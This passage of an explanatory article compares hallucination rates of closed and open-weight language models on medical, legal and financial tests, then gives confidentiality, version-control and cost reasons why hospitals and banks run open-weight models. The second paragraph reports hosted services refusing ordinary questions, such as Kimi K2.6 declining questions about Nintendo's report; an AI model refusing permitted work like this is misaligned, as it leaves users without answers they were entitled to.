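Training in reasoning may also give closed models an advantage. In HalluHard, reasoning lowered GPT-5's hallucination rate on medical guidelines from 92.8% to 83.8%, but DeepSeek's only from 89.0% to 88.1%. Fan and colleagues see a persistent gap in how well closed and open-weight models reason. The medical evidence is mixed, however. GPT-5.2 did no better on medical guidelines with reasoning (74.0%) than without it (72.7%), although it improved by 13 points in law. In Financial Touchstone, Mistral 3 without reasoning ranked fifth in accuracy, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning.

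Other differences come from the service that runs a model. Anyone can host an open-weight model, and a host may compress it, shorten its input or add a filter. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 of Spörer's questions through Moonshot's own service, including six about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. It answered all 20 when Spörer sent them through an intermediary. DeepSeek's service refused five questions about the drinks company Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Such refusals lower a model's accuracy without adding false statements. The final data for the Chinese models include only 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts.

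Test results may come from a different model than the one listed. Spörer's results for DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2 came from two runs of a service whose label doesn't specify a version, so nobody can check which model answered. The results listed for Gemini 3 Pro came from a version labelled 3.1.

The last explanation is the choice of models to average. HalluHard's closed group looks strong in the comparison above because it contains only each developer's best model. It leaves out Claude Haiku 4.5, a small closed model that hallucinated on 95.7% of medical claims, more than any open-weight model in the test. Comparing the average of all 11 closed versions without search with the average of all four open-weight ones shrinks the medical gap from 9.5 points to about 4 and the legal gap from 23 to about 9.5, so the gap is still larger in law than in medicine.

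### Why hospitals and banks run open-weight models anyway

An institution can have good reasons to accept a somewhat higher hallucination rate from an open-weight model, the most obvious being confidentiality. European data protection law gives health data special protection, and banks have to keep client accounts and unannounced deals secret. If an institution runs the model on its own servers, it doesn't have to send these records to an outside company. However, contracts and private hosting can also protect data used with a closed model. Doctors at NYU Langone, for example, use an internal version of GPT.

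Controlling which version of a model is used is harder with a closed service. A hospital may spend months testing a model before doctors use it, and the results apply only to that model with those settings. Downloaded parameters stay the same until the hospital changes them, whereas an outside provider can update or withdraw a model. Having the parameters also lets a hospital fine-tune the model on its own notes and choose its own filters. A bank that ran Kimi itself would probably avoid the refusals Spörer encountered, since they seem to have come from Moonshot's service rather than the model.

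Open-weight models can also be cheaper. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, describes very large savings once an open model can do a given task. According to Willison, Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, though that is the price of using Moonshot's service. An institution that runs the model itself has to buy or rent chips and pay people to maintain them, which makes sense only if it uses the chips heavily or has other reasons to keep the work in-house.

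Local models can also look up documents instead of answering from memory. Retrieval helped the weaker models most in the test with the German mouth cancer guideline, so a hospital with a modest open-weight model may close much of the gap this way, at least for questions that its documents answer.
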